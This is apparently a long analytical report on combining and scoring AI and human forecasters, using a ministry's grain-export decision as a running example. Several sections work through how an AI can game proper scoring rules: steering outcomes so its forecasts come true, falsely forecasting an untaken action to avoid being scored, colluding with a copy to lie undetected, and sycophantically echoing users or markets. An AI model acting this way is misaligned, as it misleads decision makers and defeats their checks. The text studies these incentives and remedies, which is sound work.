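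The proof uses the fact that, for η up to 0.5, the function exp(−η(p − y)²) is concave in p, so its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. On each question, the total weight thus shrinks by at least the factor exp(−η × the pool's score). The total starts at K, so it ends no higher than K exp(−ηL_pool) and no lower than the best forecaster's own weight, exp(−ηL_i). Comparing these two limits gives the bound. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, credit this kind of result to Kivinen and Warmuth. For losses in general, the guaranteed regret is larger and grows in proportion to √(T ln K), where T is the number of questions.

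The guarantee is relative to the best single forecaster, not the best mixture. In the example where the panel should get 29% of the weight, the algorithm would give it less than 3% after 2,000 questions, because its Brier score is 0.0036 worse than the AI's. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes combining to match the best forecaster from combining to beat it, and argues that confusing these aims can cause the puzzle. It suggests including the simple average as another candidate. In this example, the average would score 0.1061, slightly better than the AI's 0.1064, and adding it would raise the regret limit only from 1.39 to 2.20.

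The weights also change slowly because they depend on all past scores. If the AI beats the panel by 0.01 per question, it needs about 440 questions to go from half the weight to 90%. If an old version trailed by 0.01 for 400 questions, a new version that leads by 0.01 needs another 400 to get back to half. The ministry can avoid this by entering each new version as a separate forecaster with a third of the total weight. From then on, the pool's regret relative to the new version is at most 2.20.

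Late resolution is harder to fix, because the proof assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. With 260 questions open at a time, the ministry could keep a guarantee by running about 260 copies of the algorithm, each waiting for its own last question to resolve. But the regret allowed by the guarantee would grow 260-fold, to about 360 Brier points, which is too much for the guarantee to be useful over 784 questions. In practice the algorithm may still do well with delayed outcomes, but the ministry would be relying on its forecasters not changing much in three months.

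### When forecasters want weight

The guarantee applies to the forecasts people report, which may differ from their beliefs if they want more weight. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of pollsters, whose public ratings can affect their future business. The paper assumes that an expert chooses the report that maximizes her expected weight after the next outcome.

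What she reports then depends on the update rule. Suppose the ministry multiplies weights by 1 − η|p − y|. As with the absolute-distance penalty described earlier, an analyst who believes 70% does best to report 100%, and one who believes less than 50% does best to report 0%. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, one expert believes 49% and the other 100%. They report 0% and 100%, so the algorithm has to treat the question as a tie even though their beliefs clearly favour yes.

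They prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm of this kind can make average regret vanish if experts want to maximize their weight and the ministry measures accuracy by absolute loss. Squared loss avoids this problem. Multiplying each expert's weight by 1 − η(p − y)² makes their expected weight highest when their expected Brier score is lowest, so experts do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

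Hedge doesn't quite reward honest reporting, even with the Brier score, because weight depends exponentially on score. With η = 0.5, an analyst who believes 70% maximizes her expected weight by reporting 75%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that a low learning rate limits the problem. For η below 0.25, a report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is always worse for her than some other report, even if she cares about her influence many questions ahead. Setting η = 0.01 limits the distortion to 4 percentage points, but the weights then change very slowly. An AI with a lead of 0.01 per question would need about 22,000 questions to reach 90% of the weight.

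### Shares of the weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that experts care about their raw weights. Freeman and colleagues point out that influence is relative, since doubling every expert's weight doesn't change anyone's influence. An expert should therefore care about her share of the total weight, and dividing by the total can give her a reason to misreport her forecast even when the scoring rule is proper.

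In their example, one expert believes 50% and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose much of their weight, so each unit of weight she keeps becomes a larger share of the total. She can therefore gain by reporting above 50%, which improves her score if the event happens but worsens it if it doesn't. If the weights are multiplied by 1 − η times the Brier score, with η = 0.5, her best report is about 53% when there are two others and 62% when there are ten. With only one other expert, it is about 49%. This distortion matters little for a ministry with one panel and one AI, but it might matter for one that pools eleven competing systems.

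Their solution treats weight as money that experts bet. Each expert stakes a fraction η of her share, then wins or loses according to how her score compares with the weighted average:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big).$$

Here π is an expert's share and ℓ is her Brier score. Any share that some experts lose goes to the others, so the shares always add up to 1 and the ministry never has to divide by the total. Each expert's share is also a linear function of her own score, so she expects the largest share when she reports the probability she believes. In the three rounds above, this rule gives the AI 51.1%, 52.6% and 47.0%, the same as Hedge to one decimal place.

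Its guarantee is weaker, with regret of at most 2√(T ln K), or about 47 points over 784 questions, compared with 1.39 for Hedge. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on people's forecasts of American football games. It did about as well as the standard method of multiplying weights by 1 − ηℓ, but Hedge beat both. They gave every algorithm the same forecasts, so the test shows how the rule compares with the others when everyone is honest, but not how much more honest it makes forecasters.

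### What exact honesty costs

These rules need a forecast from everyone on every question. Sometimes the ministry can afford only one forecast per question, for example if it pays a forecaster to research each one. It then doesn't learn how the others would have done. Freeman and colleagues' rule, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest, has regret that grows with T^(2/3). The best methods for forecasters who are honest anyway have regret that grows with √T. Over 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, the regret is 464 under the first and 100 under the second.

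In April 2024, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that the rule's worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3), whatever its settings. They left open whether another rule that rewards exact honesty could do better. A month later, Zimmert and Marinov showed in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that a small change to the original rule does. The original scales up the chosen forecaster's loss to make up for the questions on which the ministry didn't choose her. Their version subtracts a correction from that loss, which brings the update closer to Hedge while keeping it a straight-line function of the score. The regret falls to order √(KT ln K). Requiring exact honesty therefore adds little regret here, as long as forecasters care only about the next question.

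Forecasters who plan ahead are harder to keep honest, because the share they win today affects what they can win later. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first method that makes exactly honest reports the best strategy for such forecasters and still has vanishing average regret. Before each new question, the method holds a lottery for every past question. In each lottery, it draws one forecaster at random and gives her a penalty point with a probability that rises from ½ to ¾ as her loss on that question goes from 0 to 1. It then selects the forecaster with the fewest points for the new question.

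Each lottery uses only one forecaster's score, so the method wastes most of the information. Its regret grows with √(TN) log T for N forecasters, compared with √(T log N) when everyone is honest. Ignoring log T and the constants, the regret is about 1.7 times as large for two forecasters and nearly five times as large for a hundred. The method also requires forecasters to believe that the questions are independent, which is doubtful if half the questions depend on the same harvest. Like every rule here, it assumes that a forecast doesn't change the event.

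### Why contests reward extreme forecasts

Instead of weighting forecasters, many organisations give a prize or a contract to the one with the best score. Suppose 100 forecasters enter a contest with five independent questions, and each event has a 70% chance. If all of them honestly say 70%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them says 100% every time instead, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but she wins whenever all five events happen. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so her chance of winning is about 17 times as high.

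The better forecaster may even have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a 50% chance, Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting a probability above 90% or below 10%.

Real contestants do this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

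Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Some luck is necessary. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, gives forecaster i the prize with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\Big(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j\Big),$$

where n is the number of forecasters and S is 1 minus the Brier score. Honest Alice now wins 38.7% of the time, and Bob and Charlie win 30.7% each. If Alice said 100%, her chance would fall to 30.3%. With many questions, ELF can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most.

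This needs very many questions. Suppose the ministry wants a 95% chance of choosing, from 100 forecasters, one whose average squared error from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. By Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough if everyone is honest and the best score wins. If the forecasters want to win, the formulas guarantee that result only with about 166,000 questions under multiplicative weights, or 444,000 under ELF. These are worst-case figures, so fewer questions may be enough. But 0.1 is ten times the gap the ministry wanted to detect, and detecting the smaller gap would take more questions.

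*Forecast combinations* and Witkowski and colleagues both cite work by Lichtendahl and others showing that contestants exaggerate their private information, and that this can make a simple average of their forecasts more accurate. The exaggeration has much the same effect as extremizing the average. But Witkowski and colleagues note that methods such as extremizing consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and can use honest forecasts. If a ministry extremizes forecasts that contestants have already exaggerated, the combined forecast will be overconfident. The ministry does better to pay each forecaster based on her own score, regardless of her rank.

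### Whether a trained model seeks weight

All of this theory assumes that forecasters want influence over the combined forecast. Whether an AI resembles such forecasters depends on what its training rewarded, and none of these papers tests this by training a language model with its weight in the combined forecast as the reward.

Suppose a developer trains a model on resolved questions and rewards it with the Brier score of its own forecasts. The ministry later calculates weights from the finished model's record. Those weights never affected its training, so they can't have taught it to exaggerate. The ministry can use Hedge without worrying that the AI will exaggerate like the analyst who believes 70% and reports 75%.

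The theory fits better if the reward is the weight itself, for example if a company keeps training its model on how much influence each forecast earned in a client's pool. If the reward depends only on the next update, the model resembles an expert who looks one question ahead. Training can favour the longer strategies that Komiyama and colleagues set out to prevent if the reward depends on influence over many questions. A model might also pursue influence because of a more general goal it picked up in training, and then a proper scoring rule would not guarantee honesty.

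A developer can create the same distortion by choosing among versions of a model, even if none of them has a goal. Suppose the developer tests 100 versions on the five questions above and releases the one with the best score. If 99 versions forecast 70% and one forecasts 100%, it will release the overconfident version 17% of the time. This falls to about 4% with 20 questions and close to zero with 100. The ministry should ask how many versions the developer tested and on how many questions, then start its own record with questions the developer didn't use to choose the version.

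The ministry's human forecasters fit the theory more closely than most AI systems do. They know whose forecasts get listened to, and some have careers that depend on it. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, the top 2% were named superforecasters and won a paid trip to a conference, and some later got jobs at the company that grew out of the project. If the ministry publishes its weights, its human forecasters will probably respond to them first.

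## Forecasts that change what they predict

The rules for setting weights all assume that a forecast doesn't change the event it predicts. This assumption becomes less realistic as people come to trust the AI. Suppose the ministry publishes its pooled forecast that the ban will end, and each extra percentage point in that forecast raises the real chance by 0.6 points, because traders release grain and prices fall. An extra point in the AI's own forecast then raises the chance by 0.06 points if the AI has 10% of the weight, and by 0.6 points if it has all the weight. The effect of the pooled forecast will probably grow too, if the AI's record persuades more traders to act on that forecast.

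People can also respond to an AI's predictions without coming to trust them more. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI followed a fixed policy, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards its predictions. Participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

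### How a proper score can reward steering

Suppose the ministry publishes only the AI's forecast p, and publishing it makes the chance that the ban ends equal to 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 90% would be wrong because it would produce a chance of 74%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces, called a fixed point, is 50%.

Let f be the chance that results from publishing p. The expected Brier score is

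$$(p-f)^2+f(1-f)=0.2+0.2\,p(1-p).$$

The honest forecast of 50% gets the worst possible score, 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both get 0.20. An AI that optimizes its score would therefore forecast that the ban will certainly stay or certainly end, although the real chance of it ending would then be 20% or 80%. Either forecast misstates the chance and also moves it by 30 points, and the score gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other.

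The AI gains because its forecast can reduce the unpredictable part of the score, f(1 − f).

The next table shows how the incentive grows with the AI's weight in a linear pool. The chance is now 0.28 + 0.6 times the published pool, and the panel always forecasts 70%. The AI's honest forecast is therefore also 70%, whatever its weight.

| AI's weight | AI forecast with the best expected Brier score | Resulting chance |
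|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| 25% | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| 75% | 100% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 88.0% |

When an AI's forecasts have little weight in the combined forecast, the AI gets its best score by reporting almost exactly what it believes. It can therefore build a record of accurate forecasts and be given more weight, but that record gives little evidence of what it will do once people act on its forecasts.

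### Fixed points and scoring rules

The problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for each such rule there are cases where the only fixed point scores worse than some other forecast. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

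They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big),$$

where f′ is the number of points the chance moves for each point in the forecast. The error is this slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the table, an AI with half the weight has a slope of 0.3 and a forecast 35 points above 50%, so the error is 10.5 points. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, the slope is positive and the AI exaggerates. If they are self-defeating, the AI does best to hedge towards 50%.

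In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that the probability of a run matches the forecast once readers have responded to it. But the AI gets its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

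For yes/no events, a different scoring rule can solve the problem if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rule will keep the best-scoring forecast within any chosen tolerance of the probability it produces. The rules in their proof penalize errors exponentially more as the forecast p rises. If the penalty grows like e^(Kp), the largest error is the slope divided by K, so a slope of 0.6 and a tolerance of 1 point require K = 60. The rule then penalizes a small error at 67% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error at 50%. They also prove that penalties vary exponentially under every rule with this guarantee, so an AI trained on one might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

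No proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. If the ministry asks separately about lifting the ban fully, lifting it for wheat only and keeping it in place, some error will remain. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, that error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to one probability being 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. In a quarter of cases the distance was at least 0.138. These errors can be large, but because the responses were random, the simulation is weak evidence of how strongly a real market would react.

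### Whether training teaches an AI to steer

An AI has a reason to make these errors only if it tries to improve its score by influencing outcomes. Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't directly reward this, because the model's forecasts can't change the outcomes. Retraining on new outcomes can even lead to honest forecasts, if the developer treats each batch of outcomes as fixed. In the first example, a forecast of 90% produces a chance of 74%. The retrained model forecasts 74%, which produces a chance of 64.4%, and further rounds bring the forecast down to 50%.

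However, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes several ways steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. A developer might keep whichever version scores best on live questions, even if it does so by influencing events. Or a model trained only on past events might learn to pursue accuracy in general, and use its influence once it has some.

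Researchers also disagree about whether fixed points are the right goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster that may randomise its forecasts can always learn to be calibrated about events it influences. But a calibrated forecaster can have the worst Brier score possible for those events. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A calibrated forecaster stays near 50% and scores 0.25, while a forecaster that announces 0% or 100% scores 0.01.

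Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should actively steer outcomes. That is reasonable if somebody has decided which outcome is better, but a predictable bank run earns as good a Brier score as a predictable recovery. A ministry that wants the ban lifted should say so and choose a policy to achieve it, instead of letting the outcome depend on what improves the AI's score.

### Forecasts used to choose between actions

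Sometimes no forecast can be right, because people act on it and change the outcome. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care and so lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves it at 90%. The best expected Brier score, 0.13, comes from forecasting exactly 70%, which withholds the care and leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

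The hospital can instead ask for a forecast conditional on each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The chance of dying with extra care is then 20% whatever the AI forecasts. The earlier mask mandate example fails the second condition, because a bad epidemic causes both mandates and deaths.

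But the hospital sees only the outcome of the action it takes, so it can't score the forecast for the other action. If the AI honestly forecasts 90% without the care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the AI instead falsely forecasts 95% with the care, the hospital withholds the care and never scores that forecast. The AI's expected score improves to 0.09, because it is scored only on its accurate forecast of 90%.

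Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can't be fixed with one forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The proof covers all scoring rules that treat the possible outcomes alike. A more accurate AI wouldn't help, because the AI in this example already knows both probabilities.

### Scoring each forecaster against a rival

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters for conditional forecasts and score each against the other. With the Brier score, the first forecaster's reward is

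$$J_1=(p_2-y)^2-(p_1-y)^2,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken. The second forecaster gets −J₁, so the rewards add up to zero. If the event's chance under that action is q, the first forecaster's expected reward is

$$E[J_1]=(p_2-q)^2-(p_1-q)^2.$$

The unpredictable part, q(1 − q), cancels out because it affects both forecasters equally, so neither gains from an action just because its outcome is easier to predict.

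For each action, the decision maker uses the more favourable of the two AIs' forecasts, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both AIs forecast a risk of 90% without the extra care and 95% with it. The hospital withholds the care, and both rewards are zero. If one AI switches to an honest forecast of 20% with the care, the hospital gives it. That AI then expects a reward of (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625, so the shared lie is unstable.

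Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but no forecaster gains by making them wrong. With exactly two forecasters, the decision maker can usually average their forecasts instead of using the more favourable one.

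The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat every outcome, every action and every forecaster the same way, only zero-sum rules of this kind can give the guarantee. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce this incentive by accident.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing the decision. Networks trained without a rival became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. But their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising.

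Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned. When the two rivals made slightly different forecasts, this training worked faster than removing the reward for influence. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of joint scoring on language models.

### Copies, collusion and unequal information

The easiest way to get two forecasters with the same information is to run one model twice. This can work in training if each update changes one copy's forecast while treating the other's as fixed, as in Hudson's experiments. But a trained model might expect its copy to always give the same forecast it does. It would then expect a reward of zero for any forecast, so the score would give it no reason to be honest.

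Two models can't both improve their rewards by colluding, since the rewards add up to zero. But both rewards are zero whether the models are both honest or both tell the same lie. Models that share another goal, such as saving the hospital money, can therefore lie together without lowering either reward, and the rewards won't reveal the collusion. Each model gives up the 0.5625 it could earn by being honest while the other lies, but this deters collusion only if the models care more about the reward than about the shared goal.

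*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with language-model agents trained in trading and pricing games. Cartel-like prices could not show whether the agents were enforcing a cartel. The paper's audit makes one agent deviate in a copy of the game and checks how the others respond. The ministry could run a similar test on AIs that see each other's past forecasts by changing one AI's forecast and checking whether the others retaliate. The test would miss AIs that lie in the same way without needing the threat of retaliation.

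Unequal information is a more immediate problem for the ministry if it uses its panel as the AI's rival. Suppose the ministry can try to get the ban lifted by offering fertiliser or by threatening tariffs, and the AI knows each option's real chance of success.

| Action | Real chance | Panel's forecast | AI's expected reward if it is honest about this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer fertiliser | 60% | 40% | 0.04 |
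| Threaten tariffs | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

If the AI is honest about both, the ministry compares 60% for fertiliser with the panel's 50% for tariffs and offers fertiliser. If the AI instead says 40% for fertiliser, the ministry threatens tariffs, which have only a 10% chance of working, and the AI earns a larger reward for forecasting that low chance. In general, the AI gains by steering the ministry towards the action the panel is most wrong about.

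Hudson leaves open the problem of forecasters with unequal information. Small differences between them did no harm in the experiments, so two AI systems of similar ability might work as rivals, but a panel that knows much less than the AI probably wouldn't.

### Simpler remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast secret until the event resolves. The forecast then can't affect the outcome, so a proper score rewards honesty, but nobody can use the forecast. Counterfactual scoring is a compromise. The ministry asks the AI what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, hides a random 5% of forecasts, and scores only those. The AI can't improve its score by influencing outcomes in the other 95%.

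At 20 questions a week, however, this leaves only one scored forecast a week. Collecting the 784 that the ministry needed to detect a gap of 0.01 would take 15 years. The published forecasts would also be estimates of what would happen if nobody published them. In the first example, if the ban has a 30% chance of ending when no forecast is published, publishing that 30% raises the chance to 38%.

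For conditional forecasts, the decision maker can choose partly at random, giving every action some probability, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a 1% probability is chosen, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100, so forecasts for all actions count equally on average. Boeken and colleagues prove that this restores the incentive to forecast honestly, and credit the method to Chen and colleagues (2011). *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the decision maker can still give most of the probability to the actions that look best. But the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care at random. Hudson shows that with joint scoring, the random choice can be limited to actions the decision maker would be willing to take.

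Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the unpredictable part from the score, which requires several outcomes for the same forecast. Suppose the AI forecasts a 70% chance of death without care, and the hospital withholds care from ten similar patients, nine of whom die. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.04, and subtracting 0.01 for chance variation leaves an estimated error of 0.03. The AI can't lower its expected error by steering the hospital towards more predictable outcomes, but the score still doesn't penalize a false forecast about the care that nobody received. The ministry can't use this method for a single export ban because it would have only one outcome.

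The ministry could instead reward the AI for the results of the ministry's decisions. If the reward rises with the value of the outcome to the ministry, the AI does best to give forecasts that lead to the action with the higher expected value. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small enough reward for accuracy also makes the forecast for that action honest, provided the ministry knows the minimum difference in expected value between its actions. The ministry must also put a value on every outcome. It has already done so for running out of grain, but may find it harder for a diplomatic quarrel over tariffs.

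## Forecasts that copy the crowd or please the user

People's opinions can also influence the AI's forecast. Suppose the ministry's AI can read the panel's forecasts and repeats them instead of doing its own research. It gets the same Brier score as the panel on every question, so any method that sets weights by past accuracy will give the two equal weight. But the AI has no combination value, because it never disagrees with the panel and so can't correct its errors.

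### How a copy distorts a pool

With only two forecasters, averaging a forecast with its copy does no harm. If the panel says 70% and the AI repeats it, the average is still 70%. Copying does harm if the ministry believes the two have separate evidence and so extremizes the average. With an exponent of 2, the pooled forecast rises to 84.5%, and the ministry cancels its grain order on no more evidence than the panel had.

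Copying the panel also does harm when there is a third forecaster. Suppose the ministry hires a trade consultancy that is as accurate as the panel and makes unrelated errors. The consultancy says 95%, so with equal weights the pool is 82.5% and the ministry should cancel the order. The ministry then adds the AI, giving it half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The AI copies the panel's 70%, so the panel's opinion has three quarters of the weight. The pool falls to 76.3%, and the ministry keeps the order.

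If the panel and the consultancy each have a typical error of 10 points, adding the copy raises the pool's squared error by 25%, from 0.0050 to 0.00625. A ministry that thought it had three independent forecasters would have expected a fall to 0.00375. Multiplicative weights wouldn't fix this, because the panel and its copy always have the same score. If all three forecasters are equally accurate, the panel's opinion ends up with about two thirds of the weight.

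### The copier line

ForecastBench's market questions come with a price, which makes it possible to work out what a pure copier would score. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, published that calculation on 21 August 2026. The benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's and converts the result into an index:

$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{C+B_{\text{forecaster}}-B_{\text{market}}}\right).$$

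C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August. Anyone who submitted the market's price on the day forecasts were due would score 72.26. Forecasters see a price that is ten days older and less accurate. On questions where both prices are known, the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Copying the older price scores 70.93, which is the copier line.

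Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below that line. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The 81.5 quoted earlier for copying isn't comparable with these scores, because the line changes with the date and the set of questions.

In Dominus's tests, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The tests put the 442 at a slight disadvantage because they used a newer price than the one the entries were shown. Some of the 442 may have matched the older price.

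Without the correction for running so many tests, the two strongest entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), did beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to report these two uncorrected because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because of its high score, presumably on many of the same questions, so luck may still have helped it.

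### What models do with a price

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Across 30 such comparisons, including the price improved the index by a median of 15.66 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Adding the price raised their score to 68.1, still below the copier line, which is the score they would have earned by submitting the price unchanged.

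One possible reason is excessive caution. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models live market prices and news about 1,367 events. The models mostly followed the market but gave less extreme probabilities, even when the market was almost certain. If the market price is right, moving the forecast towards 50% worsens its expected score. The models did almost as well with market data alone as with market data and news.

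A good score on market questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts questions that have no market. Stewart, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the wider research, noting that many studies give models the crowd's forecast or let them search for it. An AI forecaster is appealing because it can answer any question, but if it needs a crowd's forecast first, it is of little use to a ministry that wants to predict the effects of an export ban no market covers.

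It is harder to show that a particular forecaster copied. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. An anonymous ForecastBench entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. But an accurate forecaster will often agree with an accurate market, and half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The developers of outside entries also don't publish what their systems were shown.

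The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". That forecaster may have copied the price or agreed with it after doing research, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. An explanation can help. In the Financial Times test on interest rates, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. However, a model's explanation doesn't always describe how it reached its answer.

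### Measuring what a forecast adds

Subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's sets a useful zero point at the market's performance, but it can't change how forecasters rank if they answered the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, illustrates this with ForecastBench's July 2024 round, in which 14 of the 15 best-scoring model entries had the market price in their prompts.

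The preprint measures instead how much a forecast helps somebody who already knows the price. For a market price m and an AI forecast a, it fits the outcomes to

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=b_0+b_1\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+b_2\ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

then fits them again without the last term. The AI's contribution is the improvement in the average logarithmic score from including its forecast. Even pure noise appears to improve the fit by about 1/(2N) on N questions, so the preprint subtracts that amount.

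Over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, the models contributed about 0.001, which means that someone who knew the price could use their forecasts to give the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability, in relative terms. Newer models did no better than older ones. By the same calculation, 23 superforecasters in the 2024 round contributed about 0.09, or 9% more probability.

Part of the superforecasters' lead may come from fresher news. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions the superforecasters answered. Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. If the preprint used the older price, the superforecasters had days of news that the price didn't reflect. Most of the models in the preprint also ran with simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, some of which searched the web, contributed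 0.004, but this fell to about zero without their best round.

The ministry could run the same regression with its panel in place of the market if it has enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contribution of Δ at the 5% significance level, it needs about 3.92/Δ independent questions. That is 44 questions if Δ is 0.09, 392 if it is 0.01 and 3,920 if it is 0.001. When the AI's forecasts track the panel's closely, b₂ is a poor substitute for Δ because the regression can't separate the AI's contribution from the panel's.

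The evidence conflicts on whether showing a model the crowd's forecast makes its own forecast less informative. Tiwari and colleagues found that it halved what the models added to a combined forecast, while the preprint found no loss across 46 pairs of runs with and without the crowd's forecast. However, the preprint's models added so little in either case that there was almost nothing to lose. An extra run without the crowd's forecast costs little, so the ministry should get the AI's own forecast before showing it anyone else's.

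### Closer to the experts but less accurate

An AI that moves towards expert opinion can look better while becoming less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models forecast companies' next quarterly earnings per share from their official filings. The task had two versions, and the models saw the average of the analysts' forecasts in both. In one version, the models gave their own forecast. In the other, they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average, with instructions to keep it close to zero unless the filing gave strong reasons for a larger one.

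Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the average error also rose. If the ministry had graded forecasts by their agreement with experts, it would have preferred the less accurate version.

The 10.8 increase in mean absolute error is hard to interpret because no adjustment could be larger than 3. For some companies, the analysts' average must have been very far from the reported earnings, or recorded in different units, and a few such cases can dominate a mean. Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to these cases. The models' chance of beating the most accurate analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points, while their chance of beating the median analyst hardly changed. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

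### When agreement becomes sycophancy

In the earlier example, the AI lowered its forecast from 95% to 80% after the minister remarked that the ban would stay. Whether that was sycophantic depends on how strong the remark was as evidence. If the minister is 1.5 times as likely to make it when the ban will stay as when it won't, the AI's odds of 19 to 1 should fall to 12.7 to 1, or 92.7%. Then 2.3 points of the drop would be justified and the other 12.7 would be sycophancy.

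The hard part is knowing how much weight the opinion deserves. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking a model for the same forecast under three conditions. In the first, the model sees a piece of evidence and no opinion. In the second, the prompt adds that a named person believes the event will happen. In the third, the user states that belief as their own, writing "I believe".

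They also check the forecasts against Bayes' rule. The model states its probability before the evidence, P(X), and how likely the evidence E would be if the event happened and if it didn't. Its forecast after the evidence should then be

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \text{not }X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

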